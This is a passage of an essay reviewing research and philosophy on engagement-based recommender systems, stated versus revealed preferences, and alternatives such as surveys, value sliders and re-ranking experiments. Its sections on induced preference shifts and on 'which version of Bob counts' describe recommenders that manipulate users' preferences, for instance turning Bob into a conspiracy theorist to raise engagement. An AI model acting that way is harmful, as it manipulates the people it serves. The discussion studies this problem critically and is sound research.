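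The experiment's main limitation as evidence about recommenders is that it measured time spent, not the effects of ranking. People might also overuse a purely chronological feed, and the six apps included web browsers, which have no central ranking. A test of ranking would compare the posts it picks with the posts people would otherwise have seen.

### What Twitter's ranking picked out

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made that comparison in February 2023 on Twitter, now X. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants went through all the tweets in random order and answered several questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets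 like it.

Across all tweets, people preferred the ranked ones by only 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread). Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. Twitter users saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day with a chronological feed than with a ranked one. These figures measure different things, but together they suggest that ranking got people to see far more tweets without giving them tweets they wanted much more.

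The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They showed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, and reading them made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

Following angry accounts can't explain the difference in anger, because the chronological tweets also came from followed accounts, although earlier recommendations may have influenced whom people followed. People's answers about political tweets are evidence against another possible explanation, that they want the angriest posts from those accounts.

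Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preference, meaning what people say they want when asked. They kept the ten tweets each person said they most wanted, out of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed also had fewer tweets from political opponents, and readers' feelings about the two sides were no better than with Twitter's ranking.

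What people say they want differs from what they engage with, but giving them what they say they want isn't automatically better for public debate. The simulation was a limited test because it had only twenty tweets per person to draw on, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, and nobody used the resulting feed. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

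The audit captured a single moment for each person, but a newer study followed people for two months. It compared an engagement-based feed and a chronological one with a feed that ranked toxic posts and very frequent posters lower. Northwestern University (2026) reports that diversifying feeds cut exposure to toxic content while preserving people's enjoyment of the platform. If so, at least some of what engagement ranking promotes doesn't add to people's enjoyment.

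### Ten coins for an ideal feed

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what people engaged with to what the same people said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, ranging from fact-checks to conspiracy theories, and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to what they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but they hadn't engaged with the high-quality sources any more.

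The final sample of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 can't show how common the gap is. Kim and colleagues left out four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to interview people who had one. Their test for a gap was also lenient, counting anyone who engaged with a kind of low-quality news and then gave that kind no more than one coin. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so giving a post one coin hardly meant rejecting it.

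The interviews are better evidence of what people think a feed should be. Each participant acted as the recommender for an invented user, such as an undecided 18-year-old, and arranged a feed from a pool of 15 posts. They put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than random orderings did.

These feeds also mixed left-wing and right-wing content about as much as the engagement-ranked one, which seems to conflict with the Twitter result. This is probably because participants were choosing for somebody else and explaining their choices aloud to an interviewer, so they may well have picked a more balanced mix than they would want for themselves. The engagement-ranked feed also wasn't personalised, which made it easier to beat.

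### The work of steering a recommender

Perhaps users could solve the problem themselves by being careful about what they click. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, October 2025) works out when that would be worth the effort. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Everyone listens for longer when the singer is playing, so a system that maximises engagement favours the singer. In the model, the person's reflective side decides whether to start listening, and impulse decides for how long. To get calm music, the person has to refuse the singer's songs.

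Refusing has a cost, because the singer's songs are worth something too. Call the value of a tempting item t and the value of a better one g. Accepting whatever comes brings t every time. In the simplest case, one refusal brings nothing now, and g every time after that. If the person counts each future step at a fraction γ of the step before it, accepting is worth t/(1−γ) in total and refusing is worth γg/(1−γ). Refusing pays when γg is greater than t. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the person takes into account:

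horizon needed = g/(g−t)

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the person has to think five steps ahead to steer the recommender. If the singer is worth 9, they have to think ten steps ahead. Steering is hardest when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one, although less is at stake then. For someone who doesn't look that far ahead, the best choice by their own judgment is to give in each time, and the recommender will keep serving the singer.

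The condition applies when most other users are happy with the tempting items. The system bases its starting guess on their behaviour, so people with less common wishes have to do the most work.

A "not interested" button shortens the horizon needed. Suppose that pressing it takes a little effort, c, and that a better item holds the user's attention for a fraction r as long as a tempting one. The horizon then falls to (g − rt + c)/(g − t). With g = 10, t = 8, r = 1/2 and c = 1, it drops from 5 steps to 3.5. The button lets people accept some of the tempting items and still show what they want, so X's heavy penalty for "not interested" makes sense.

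Shirali's analysis is theoretical and uses no data from real users. It assumes that people know what each item is worth to them and that the system interprets every refusal correctly. The real burden is probably heavier, since mistakes are easy to make. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study liked a single conspiracy post and was then shown many more.

### Platforms that use more than engagement

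No platform runs the pure engagement maximiser in these models, as defenders of platforms can object and Brown accepts. Platforms that penalise clickbait in their ranking formulas, for instance, are directly trying to make feeds less moreish. Many platforms also add predictions of how users would answer survey questions, though Milli and colleagues say engagement still dominates because survey answers are much rarer.

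The reply refutes the broadest version of the criticism, that feeds are as addictive as their designers can make them. In the moreishness table, a feed that only maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. The estimates of what platforms are worth to people suggest that real feeds stop well short of that. These estimates aren't decisive, because even a feed that only maximises engagement would leave some benefit to people with little else to do.

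The reply doesn't account for the evidence from real products. Milli and colleagues tested the ranking Twitter was using, with whatever corrections it contained, and people still preferred the political tweets from the chronological feed. The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment applied to the ordinary versions of Facebook and YouTube.

Penalties also usually apply to a type of content, while the conflict between what someone engages with and what they want is particular to that person, and better classifiers won't fix this. A penalty for clickbait demotes a celebrity quiz even for someone who looks forward to it, and does nothing about the excellent chess videos that keep someone else up until two in the morning.

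## The case that some values cannot be read from data

Critics of engagement think platforms measure the wrong thing, but platforms might be able to measure the right one. A platform could ask the man with the chess videos when he would like to go to bed. Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that this would be enough, even with complete records and well-chosen questions. They think some values don't fit on a single scale, and that people decide others for themselves, sometimes only when somebody asks.

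### A million dollars for a friend

A ranking formula sets how much of one outcome makes up for another. Under the weights that X published in August 2026, one expected report lowers a post's score as much as 468 expected likes would raise it. If a platform wanted its feed to keep close friends in touch, it could add a term for that, but the term would need a weight, which would set how many extra minutes of viewing could make up for two friends losing touch.

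Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that being a friend involves refusing to set a rate at which the friendship could be exchanged for money. Ruth Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, lays out his argument in detail before rejecting it. She imagines a billionaire offering her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. Most people would refuse the offer and resent the suggestion that they might accept. Raz thinks this reaction is part of what friendship is, so someone who lacked it might enjoy other people's company but wouldn't be their friend.

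Raz acknowledges that people give up time with friends for money. Someone might move far away for a better-paid job, and nobody would accuse them of selling their friends. Similarly, many people who would refuse a lump sum to breathe in a carcinogen accept higher wages for work that exposes them to one. Raz explains that taking money for not seeing someone symbolises a lack of respect for them, while moving for work does not. This is a problem for anyone who infers values from behaviour. On Raz's view, a woman who moves away from her friends for an extra $15,000 a year has not put a price on them, but a job site that observes the move might conclude that they are worth that much to her.

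Raz then asks what people must believe about friendship and money for their refusal of the offer to express a high regard for friends. If they thought friendship was worth less than the money, or the same, refusing would make little sense. If they thought it was worth more, they should be eager to buy friends, but they aren't. (On that view, Chang remarks, her friendship with Eve would be a bargain at $99.99.) The remaining possibility is that they consider friendship and money incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and the two aren't equally good. Raz concludes that only people who believe this are capable of having friends. He doesn't say that everyone else is mistaken, since someone who cares more about money may be living a different kind of life.

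Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) and a later essay, without relying on what friends believe. She thinks calling something good means, roughly, that it makes sense to value it, and that people rightly value different things in different ways, such as loving their mothers and admiring paintings. Someone torn between her mother's life and a friendship asks what she owes her mother and her friend, not which has more value. Anderson thinks a comparison with no practical use is neither true nor false. A recommender that scores every item treats them all as containing more or less of the same thing. Anderson would consider this the wrong way to value some items, whatever their scores.

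### Ranking without prices

Someone with one free evening may still have to choose between visiting a friend and working an extra shift, and a feed has to put something at the top. Chang argues that if friendship and money were incomparable, nobody could justify a choice between them on their merits.

Chang also thinks Raz requires too much of friends, since she can judge that Eve's friendship is worth more than a dollar and still be Eve's friend. Incommensurability also works in both directions. If money can't measure friendship, then friendship can't measure money either, so believing this is an odd way to hold friendship in high regard. And people may be reluctant to buy friends only because nobody can. Chang imagines offering God a yacht in return for a shared history with a new friend. A lonely person with plenty of possessions should take that deal, and probably would.

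She replies to Anderson that comparing two things doesn't require a common unit. One friendship is better than another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in one. A painting by Monet has more merit than a finger painting, but the difference is in quality rather than amount. Comparisons that seem silly in the abstract can be useful, for example to the judge of a youth art contest who has to compare doggerel with subway graffiti.

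Chang proposes that some goods are "emphatically" better than others, rather than incommensurable with them. Her friendship with Eve is emphatically better than a million dollars if it is better than that sum and would still be better however much the billionaire added. This explains the refusal without ruling out comparison. The idea applies to particular friendships rather than to friendship in general. Chang describes a stilted friendship with a local butcher, which is worth having but is not better than a million dollars.

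For recommenders, Chang's reply supports ranking, but not ranking by a weighted sum. In a weighted sum, enough of one thing always makes up for the loss of another, unless its amount is limited. Viewing time has no obvious limit, so a gripping enough film could outrank any message from Eve. Designers can avoid this by putting messages from close friends at the top, then ordering everything else by score. No amount of viewing time will then move Eve's message down, and nobody has to assign the message a numerical value. Designers would still need a way to identify Eve, but not the butcher, as a close friend, and a count of their messages might not be enough.

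Sorting twice doesn't help with what Chang, in several later papers, calls hard choices. Suppose someone is choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, and after much thought finds neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would decide it, but for most people it wouldn't. Chang concludes that the careers are "on a par", meaning they are comparable without being better, worse or equal. No single score can represent this. If both careers scored 7, a higher salary might raise law to 7.1, and the recommender would rank it first.

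A system could instead keep separate scores, such as one for income and one for music, and rank one option above another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. Suppose law scores 6 for income and 1 for music, better-paid law scores 6.1 and 1, and the clarinet scores 3 and 9. Better-paid law then ranks above law, but neither ranks above or below the clarinet. The system would show the options and leave the choice to the user. Chang thinks people in this position can make one option better for them by committing to it. If she is right, earlier data couldn't have shown which career was better, because neither career was better until the person chose one.

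### People like you

Casey Doyle, the philosopher who objected to trusting a wristband's reading of one's mood, thinks the problem is that such systems predict what someone feels or wants from a reference class, a set of other people who resemble that person in some way. *Listening to algorithms* (2024) draws a parallel with predictive algorithms in criminal law. Most people would object to a court that convicted a man because 95 percent of men with his background were guilty, even if the statistic was correct. He can reasonably ask the court to look at what he did.

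Katrina Geddes has a similar complaint about judges who use such algorithms. The algorithms' authority comes from patterns across a population, while the law has traditionally tried to judge the individual. Doyle thinks people may also insist on being an exception when the prediction is about their own minds, because what they believe, want and intend is up to them. On this account, people have authority over their own minds because they decide what to believe, want and intend, not because they are especially good at observing themselves.

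*Prediction and Decision* (2026) helps explain the difference between predicting what someone will do and deciding what to do. A person can predict whether they will lose the same way they would for anyone else, by looking for whatever makes losing likely. Deciding what to do requires reasons for doing it. Suppose a smoker learns that nine in ten people like her who try to quit start again within a year. That is a reason to expect that she will be smoking next year, but it isn't a reason to smoke. A recommender can collect any amount of evidence about what she is likely to do, and none of it need be a reason for her to do it.

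The legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt raises the problem that one person belongs to many groups. In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019), she argues that a model of a person depends on its designers' choices, such as which data to use, so no model of a person is definitive. Take Farah, the progressive Muslim whose feed filled up with conservative posts. It could be true both that 70 percent of the women in her neighbourhood want such posts and that only 10 percent of the women who follow the same accounts as she does want them.

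As a statistician would point out, the platform can combine the two figures or test which predicts Farah's clicks better. These methods address what Farah will click on, but they don't show which group's values Farah shares. Hildebrandt doesn't reject machine learning, but she wants the people it affects to help design and test it, and to have a right to privacy that protects whatever the models leave out.

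In *The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity* (2021), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane makes the stronger claim that people are inherently unpredictable, and that software which sorts them into categories often reproduces old conventions and stereotypes. But recommenders can predict which jokes people will like slightly more accurately than their friends can, which suggests that people are at least partly predictable. The concern about stereotypes is more convincing, because a model that is right on average can still be regularly wrong about people who resemble few others, and collaborative filtering seems to struggle with unusual tastes.

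Even perfect predictions wouldn't amount to knowing someone, according to *better than they know themselves* (2023). It argues that people's partial and biased understanding of themselves is part of who they are, so a system that bypassed it wouldn't know them as they are. This may well be right about what it means to know somebody, but it matters less when a platform is only suggesting a film.

### Deferring to a prediction or considering it

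Brown replied to Doyle that Ellie House considered what her feed suggested but didn't defer to it. Doyle accepts this distinction and intends the argument to cover only people who take a prediction at face value. Brown adds that reasoning from the experiences of similar people is often sensible. Someone deciding whether to have a child might reasonably ask how parents much like them have found it.

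This is a good defence of people who see a prediction and can think about it. Feeds often don't give them that chance, because the recommender uses its prediction to choose what to show. House could wonder about the series Netflix recommended, but not about the ones it left out.

The problem is worse in a matching system, where someone else relies on the prediction. If a job site leaves a woman off a recruiter's list because employers rarely hired people with similar histories, she can't consider or dispute the prediction, and may never learn of it. She is in much the same position as the defendant. Doyle's argument is therefore much stronger against hiring software than against film recommendations, where it has little force.

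### Preferences that appear when someone asks

Even if platforms consulted people more, people wouldn't always have an answer ready. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence for this in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In one experiment, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. One gave them an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave them a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Most of the gamblers who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Since the two questions produced opposite answers, probably neither revealed a preference the gamblers already had.

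Brown imagines an everyday version in which a lawyer becomes frustrated with her career only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in it. As she thinks about the question, she starts to want to be a painter. Brown accepts that the conversation helped create this desire, but thinks people who want to be happy must still base their desires on facts about themselves, such as which surroundings suit them.

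People seem to construct some of their preferences when they choose, but not all of them. In the MovieLens study, people's guesses about films they had forgotten seeing agreed fairly well with ratings they had given years earlier. People probably construct more of their preferences when a choice is unfamiliar, like a casino bet or a change of career, than when they are picking another film.

### Eight charts from the same songs

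Other people's choices also affect what someone picks, and each pick then becomes data. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) measured this effect on Music Lab, a website they had built. Its 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to songs by 48 unknown bands, rate them and then download them for free.

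About a fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the others at random into eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The team ran the experiment twice with different people, each time with about 700 in each world. The first time, the songs appeared in random order. The second time, visitors who could see the counts saw the most downloaded songs at the top, much as in a ranked feed.

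The charts in the eight worlds varied much more than chance would explain, though they should have been similar if downloads simply recorded taste. In an essay on the experiment, *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, Watts gives the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th among people who couldn't see the download counts but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in that group's top five had only a 50 percent chance of finishing in a world's top five.

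Salganik and colleagues also found that hits took a larger share of downloads in each of the eight worlds than among people choosing independently. Sorting the list by popularity made the charts more unequal and harder to predict. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

The experiment doesn't show that the counts changed anyone's taste. The typical visitor listened to one song and downloaded none, so the counts may mainly have affected which song people tried. Either way, a recommender that learned from the downloads would treat "Lockdown" as a hit in one world and a flop in another. A platform can reduce this problem as the researchers did, by showing some users a list without popularity counts and recording what they choose.

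### Making users easier to please

A recommender designed to keep engagement high over months can do so by finding items that suit a user or by shifting the user's preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate, before a company releases a new recommender, how far it would shift people's preferences.

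Their method starts from records of what users saw and what they chose. It describes items and users with lists of numbers, as matrix factorisation does, but the user's numbers can change after every choice. A neural network learns to infer the user's current numbers by finding preferences that would explain the user's next choice.

The team can then test a recommender that no real user has used. The recommender offers a set of items, and the network predicts which one the user would pick. That pick is added to the user's history, which the network uses to infer the user's next preferences. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of how the recommender would change people's preferences.

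Not every shift is bad, so the team compares the result with two baselines. One is the preferences users started with. The other is the preferences they would have developed if the recommender had shown them items at random, which the team calls "natural" shifts. For both baselines, the team calculates how engaging the user's picks would have been to someone with those preferences:

| Recommender | Engagement, by current preferences | By starting preferences | By "natural" preferences |
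| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans for the long term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term planning produced the most engagement, but it changed users' preferences so much that their earlier selves would have got nothing from what they now chose. Adding the two baseline measures to the recommender's objective largely prevented this, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though few companies would see it that way.

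All these users were simulated. The team designed them to drift towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, so the results show what a recommender could do to such people, not what any real one has done. The network's estimates were also rough. For one recommender that the team trained without the penalty, the three measures added up to 3.36, but the network estimated the total at 7.17. It still ranked the recommenders in the right order. Nobody could check the total on a real platform, because nobody can observe preferences directly. It is also doubtful whether a random feed is a natural baseline, since random picks from a site full of angry clips would presumably change people too.

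### When the score becomes the goal

Platforms can also change what people care about just by showing them numbers. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes people with rich and subtle values who enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and begin to pursue the simplified version instead. For example, someone might buy a fitness tracker to get healthier and end up caring about the step count, or join Twitter to talk to people and end up chasing likes and retweets.

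Nguyen would object even to a fairly accurate number. Institutions need measures that work the same way for everyone, while people's own values should fit their lives and change as they learn. Someone who adopts the institution's measure gives up that fit. Nguyen's argument is philosophical and doesn't establish how often this happens. A step count may also do more good than harm for someone who would otherwise get little exercise.

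Value capture can make a proxy look better than it is. Suppose a platform asks its users whether likes matter. If years of posting have made them care about likes, they will say yes, and engagement will seem to track what people want. The proxy will have become more accurate because people changed to match it. *Values Shape Optimizers Shape Values* argues more generally that human values and the systems optimising for them continually change each other, so researchers should study them together.

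### Which version of Bob counts

Perhaps a designer could allow for all this by building preference change into the system's model. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine what such a system should aim for. In their main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently never wants to see them, but if the system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see them.

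Suppose that leaving Bob alone scores 0. Showing him the first conspiracy theory scores −100, because he still hates them, and every later one scores 100. After two steps the system breaks even, and after three it is 100 ahead. A system that adds up satisfaction as it occurs will therefore convert Bob whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over the long term have roughly this objective. They compare it with seven alternatives:

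| What the system aims for | Main problem |
| --- | --- |
| Satisfaction at each moment | Rewards changing Bob into someone easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction judged by his final preferences | Ignores what he wanted before he changed |
| Satisfaction judged by his starting preferences | Can stop him from changing his mind for good reasons |
| Satisfaction judged by the preferences he would have had without the system | Gives up on helping him to improve on those preferences |
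| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how his preferences develop | May leave little to do except nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Satisfaction judged by the "correct" preferences | Somebody has to decide which those are |
| Results that every possible version of Bob likes at least as much as doing nothing | May leave doing nothing as the only option |

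A system that sticks to someone's starting preferences can serve them badly. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that kept optimizing for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Most people will feel that Bob's original preferences should count and the conspiracy theorist's shouldn't. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can reverse that intuition. Suppose the system instead persuades a man who hates exercise to take up running, and he comes to love it. The scores would again be −100 once and 100 from then on. So even a complete record of what each version of a person wants doesn't show which version the system should serve. This is probably the best argument that some values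 can't be read from data, because it holds even if friendship can be compared with other things and people are predictable.

### Influence people can accept

Defenders of recommenders can reply that every adviser changes the people they advise. Brown imagines a mother asking her son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. Her question may well change what he wants, and nobody would call that manipulation. Carroll and colleagues agree that influence can be the purpose of a system, as with educational software or a therapy chatbot. Changing someone's preferences therefore isn't enough to condemn a recommender, and critics have to explain which changes are legitimate.

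The last objective in the table is meant to avoid that argument. It permits influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would be at least as happy with the result as with no system. Introducing a jazz fan to a good new pianist would probably pass. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would fail, but so would getting the reluctant man to run, and so would much of children's schooling.

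Another approach is to look at how the change came about. The mother gives her son something to think about, and he knows who is asking and can ignore her. The system that converts Bob does so without giving him reasons or disclosing its goal. A platform can record such things, including whether it explained a recommendation and whether the user could turn it off. Data can therefore help show whether an influence was acceptable, once somebody has made the moral judgement about what to look for.

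Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a single correct objective, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other without one. For example, someone may be right both to hold a friend to her diet on Monday and to share a pizza with her on Friday.

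## Whether surveys, quality scores and user controls give a better target

A platform can find a better target than engagement without first deciding which version of a person to serve. Reformers think the main problem is the signal platforms optimize for, and that companies could fix much of it by asking users about particular posts, scoring posts for quality and letting people adjust their own feeds. Platforms have used all of these methods for years. More recently, researchers have tested bigger changes by using browser extensions to re-rank people's real feeds.

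### From a few answers to a score for every post

In an item-level survey, a platform asks a user about one item, for example whether it was worth their time. The platform can ask about only a tiny fraction of what it shows, so it has to predict the other answers. It surveys a random sample of users about a random sample of posts, then trains a model on the replies, using facts about the post, the user and past engagement. It predicts likes the same way. The model can then estimate how likely any user is to call any post worth their time. The platform weights that estimate and adds it to the ranking formula.

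Random sampling is an advantage of these surveys, because a small minority of users produces most of the likes and comments. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, five of the seven platforms said they already used such surveys. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers, though some did better. A correlation of 0.2 is low. It means the predictions account for about 4 percent of the variation in answers, and even the weakest forecaster in the MovieLens study did better.

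A weak prediction can still be useful when there are many posts to choose from. Suppose users would say that half of all posts were worth their time, and a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with their answers. If the model is well calibrated, so that users say yes to 60 percent of the posts it gives a 60 percent chance, its predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1, which is 0.2 times the standard deviation of the answers (0.5 when they are coded as 0 or 1). Most predictions then fall between 0.4 and 0.6. But if the platform ranks 500 candidates by this prediction alone and shows the top ten, those ten will have an average prediction of about 0.74, assuming that the predictions follow a bell curve and vary as much among one user's candidates as across the platform. The user would therefore find about 74 percent of the posts shown worthwhile, compared with 50 percent if they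 were picked at random.

But no platform ranks by the survey alone, and in a weighted sum the other terms can easily outweigh a small difference in predicted survey answers. Without the survey term, the friend's news scored 0.55 and the angry clip 1.00. Suppose the model gives the news a 0.55 chance of being worth the user's time and the clip 0.45. The difference is only 0.10, so the survey term needs a weight above 4.5, more than a comment gets, to put the news first. A company could add the term with a small weight, say truthfully that it uses surveys, and barely change the feed.

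Survey answers also depend on the wording. Several workshop participants had found that people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from a question about whether it would make other people angry. On five-point scales, most people pick 4 or 5, so one YouTube survey offered choices up to "absolutely outstanding".

Even so, surveys seem to have done some good. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by how likely people were to say a post was worth their time, and misinformation received 12 percent fewer views. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, although Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

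### Quality scores and the long run

A quality score rates an item the same way for every user. Facebook, for example, has compared a website's traffic from Facebook with its traffic from the rest of the web, since a site that depends heavily on Facebook may be gaming the feed. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice.

Participants in the workshop often found that low-quality items drew more engagement, but in tests at YouTube and Facebook, ranking for quality reduced engagement only at first. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and then rose above that of a comparison group. Facebook ran roughly the opposite test by removing many quality terms from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, seeing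 about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active.

These results are probably the best evidence for the reformers, because they suggest that part of the conflict between quality and profit depends on when the results are measured. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies typically decide on a launch after experiments of one or two weeks. YouTube's change would have looked like a mistake in a test that short. But watch time and activity are still measures of engagement, so the tests don't show that people were glad they stayed.

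Someone also has to define quality, and a company that decides which videos are trashy can be accused of snobbery. One way around this is to look at who likes a post. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments popular with a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than comments popular with one side, and led to less bullying. Ranking by this kind of agreement is called bridging. X uses a version of it to choose which of its users' fact-checking notes to display.

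### Sliders for nineteen values

The simplest alternative to having a company guess what people want is to let them set it themselves, but on most of the platforms at the workshop, only a few percent of users used any control beyond following accounts. One platform had raised participation as much as tenfold by making a control easier to find.

The few people who use controls can help everyone else. Facebook used clicks on the small cross in the corner of a post to train a model of what people would dislike. Adding its predictions to the ranking raised the "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3 percent and cut the prevalence of viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 percent. But people also report and block posts to push down views they oppose.

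Existing controls mostly apply to topics, accounts and single posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built controls for values instead, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, such as caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with those that tend to conflict on opposite sides.

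GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, scores each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. Users give each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's rank depends on the dot product of the scores and weights. Suppose someone sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and all other values to 0. A post that scores 6 for caring and 2 for achievement gets (1 × 6) + (−0.5 × 2) = 5. The same arithmetic matches films to viewers, but here people can read the names of the traits and choose their own weights.

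On 4,562 posts that several people had already labelled, the model's scores differed from the average human score by 0.95 points, while a typical person's differed from the average of the others by 1.07. So the model is about as reliable as one person, but people disagree quite a lot about which values a post expresses. The scale also gives 0 both to posts that attack a value and to posts unrelated to it, so the caring slider can't distinguish a post mocking charity from one about the weather.

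To test the method, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed 141 people two unlabeled versions of their own X feed side by side. One was in X's order, and the other ranked posts by a single value that mattered to the participant. Participants picked the value-ranked feed 76.1 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The rate was 89.7 percent when the value was caring, but 47.1 percent, no better than chance, when it was avoiding upset to others.

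In a second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider later recognised their feed 72.6 percent of the time, while those who moved more than one recognised it 61.5 percent of the time. If people guess whenever they can't tell, those who moved more than one slider could tell in only about 23 percent of trials. That is low for a system meant to let people balance several values at once.

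Among the 47 people who could move all the sliders, the resulting order of posts had almost no correlation with X's. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. This is weak evidence, since shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near zero. X had also already selected every post, so the comparison covers only how those posts were ordered. The experiments tested whether people recognised their feeds in a single session, and didn't test whether they would rather use them.

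### Asking people while they scroll

People forget about sliders on a settings page, as they usually do with controls. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) put questions into the feed instead. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Users describe what they want to see more of or avoid, such as scientific fun facts or video game clips. As they scroll, Compass occasionally displays a question about whether a borderline video fits the description. It also suggests new preferences, for instance when a user dislikes a clip after watching several similar ones.

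When fewer than 6 percent of recent videos match a preference, Compass searches for matching videos and simulates watching and liking them in a background tab, because faking behaviour is the practical way to convey what someone wants to YouTube's recommender. If that isn't enough, it inserts videos directly, and it deletes unwanted ones before the user reaches them. This automates the tedious steering that Shirali analysed.

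Eight people used Compass for ten days, while seven used a version in which they had to visit a separate page to change their preferences or realign the feed. The Compass users refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. One person in that group forgot the software was there. The Compass users also felt more in control, and videos they had asked for made up 49.3 percent of their feeds, compared with 20.3 percent in the other group.

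The share of requested videos was higher partly because Compass inserts such videos itself. The effects on outcomes closer to welfare are less clear. Compass users rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but neither difference was statistically significant. They reported no greater awareness of what they were consuming, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how much content they saw that they wanted to avoid. With 15 people, the study could have detected only very large differences, so these results don't rule out a benefit. Barua and colleagues call their findings suggestive.

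People's requests may matter more than the statistics. People mostly named topics, such as Beatles history or New York restaurants, and seldom mentioned compulsive use or the pace of the feed. The man with the chess videos could easily use Compass to get more of them.

### Six months of altered feeds

Sliders and questions let each user choose the goal. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) instead chose goals for everybody and measured the results. Their main target was affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

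They recruited 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election, a browser extension sent the top few dozen posts in each feed to the team's server before displaying them. The team randomly assigned each person to the ordinary ranking or one of five alternative rankers. Three came from a contest that academics judged, and the team picked the other two. The table gives each ranker's effect in standard deviations, with an asterisk where the result is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

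| Ranker | What it did | Polarisation | Reported experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Bridging with less toxicity | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
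| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model rated as interesting to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Added news | Inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets, matched to the user's usual topics | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

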